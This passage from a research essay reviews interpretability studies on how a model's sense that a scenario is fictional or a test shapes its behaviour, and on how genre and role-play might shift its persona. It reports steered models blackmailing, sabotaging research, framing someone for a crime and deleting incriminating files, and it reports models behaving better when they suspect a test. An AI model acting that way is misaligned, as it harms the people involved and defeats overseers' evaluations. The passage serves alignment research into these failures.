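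This is evidence that a model's representations of what kind of situation a text describes can affect its conduct. But the effect is evidence against claim (a), because if that claim were right, making the scenario seem less fictional should have improved the model's behaviour. Claim (b) can explain the effect in the same way as it explains Opus 4's better conduct when it suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on very similar scenarios, so it could have learned to associate a sense that something is fake with the kind of text in which the Assistant always refuses.

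Later results fit this explanation. Anthropic repeated the experiment, with somewhat different directions and tests, on Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on scenarios of this sort, and judged the effect on behaviour noticeably weaker. Blackmail increased slightly under some interventions but not under random ones, and the rates of sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime did not change. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, random features also made behaviour a little worse, so part of the effect came simply from disturbing the model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

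Several other explanations remain. The inhibited directions might contain some ethical content as well as a sense of fakeness. Anthropic's researchers think this unlikely, because neither the features nor the sentence pairs refer to good or bad conduct, but they can't exclude it. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one case, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted incriminating files without discussing the matter. Or thinking about a test may simply remind a model of its principles.

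In longer simulated conversations, inhibiting the feature for fake content mostly made Sonnet 4.5 go along with harmful instructions and leading situations. It did not begin to pursue harmful aims of its own, so any new persona it had adopted was more like a compliant employee than a thriller's villain.

The effect also varied between tests. Inhibiting the features led to misconduct in a few percent of scenarios about sabotaging research and in none about financial crimes. In an earlier snapshot without steering, the features' activity predicted misconduct only weakly, so the features probably explain a small part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

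### Fictional frames and the model's own part

*The Pain Axis* (2026) used 420 conversations that included either lines expressing suffering or neutral lines, and measured how far apart the two kinds lay along a model's internal direction for pain. Presenting the lines as dialogue between two characters in a book the user was writing shrank the gap to 0.22 of its usual size. Assigning the model a character to play did not shrink it.

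A fictional frame can greatly weaken a model's internal response even when the scenario is the same. However, this frame also meant the model was no longer one of the speakers. When the researchers only swapped the roles of user and assistant, the gap shrank to 0.77. Being a bystander may explain some of the larger drop under the fictional frame.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a similar difference. Conversations in which a model appears to have played a role can substantially alter its internal representation of which statements are factual. Two science-fiction stories that a user had openly requested had much less effect, though the one about a conscious language model with the model's own name had somewhat more effect than the one about a civilisation inside the sun. If character works the same way, an inbox that casts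 the model as a participant should affect the model's character more than a thriller it has been asked to write. The blackmail scenario used such an inbox, and nothing in it marked it as a story.

### From document type to persona

None of these studies traces a change from genre through persona to behaviour. Liu, Joshi and colleagues changed narrative components and examined the resulting text, and Wang et al., Lu et al. and Nadaf did the same with personas. Anthropic changed representations of fake and fictional content and examined behaviour, but did not measure whether a persona feature changed in between. Researchers have located a full posterior over tasks only in small networks, and nobody has found one for genre.

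Anthropic's researchers noticed that a feature for fraud and deception in Claude Opus 4.5 often became active when someone asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for practising customer service. This hints at a connection between a type of text, role-play, and a feature associated with a bad trait. But the model may only have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, and the researchers did not intervene on the representation of either the genre or the trait to find out.

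The most direct attempt comes from Liu and colleagues, who had compared harmful advice framed as examples with the same advice framed as documents. They could read this framing from the activations of gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Steering along the direction they found gave a negative result, so they did not establish that it controls the persona. Their framing variable also concerns document type and does not involve plot.

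If blocking a genre direction failed to prevent a persona shift, the result would be hard to interpret. Nadaf cleared a persona subspace from part of a trained model's weights and found that about 97 percent of the structure re-formed in the cleared space. If genre is equally redundant, blocking one direction could leave most of a real effect in place. A clear positive result would be easier to interpret, provided the genre direction came from texts without villains and the toxic persona feature became active only after the genre had changed.
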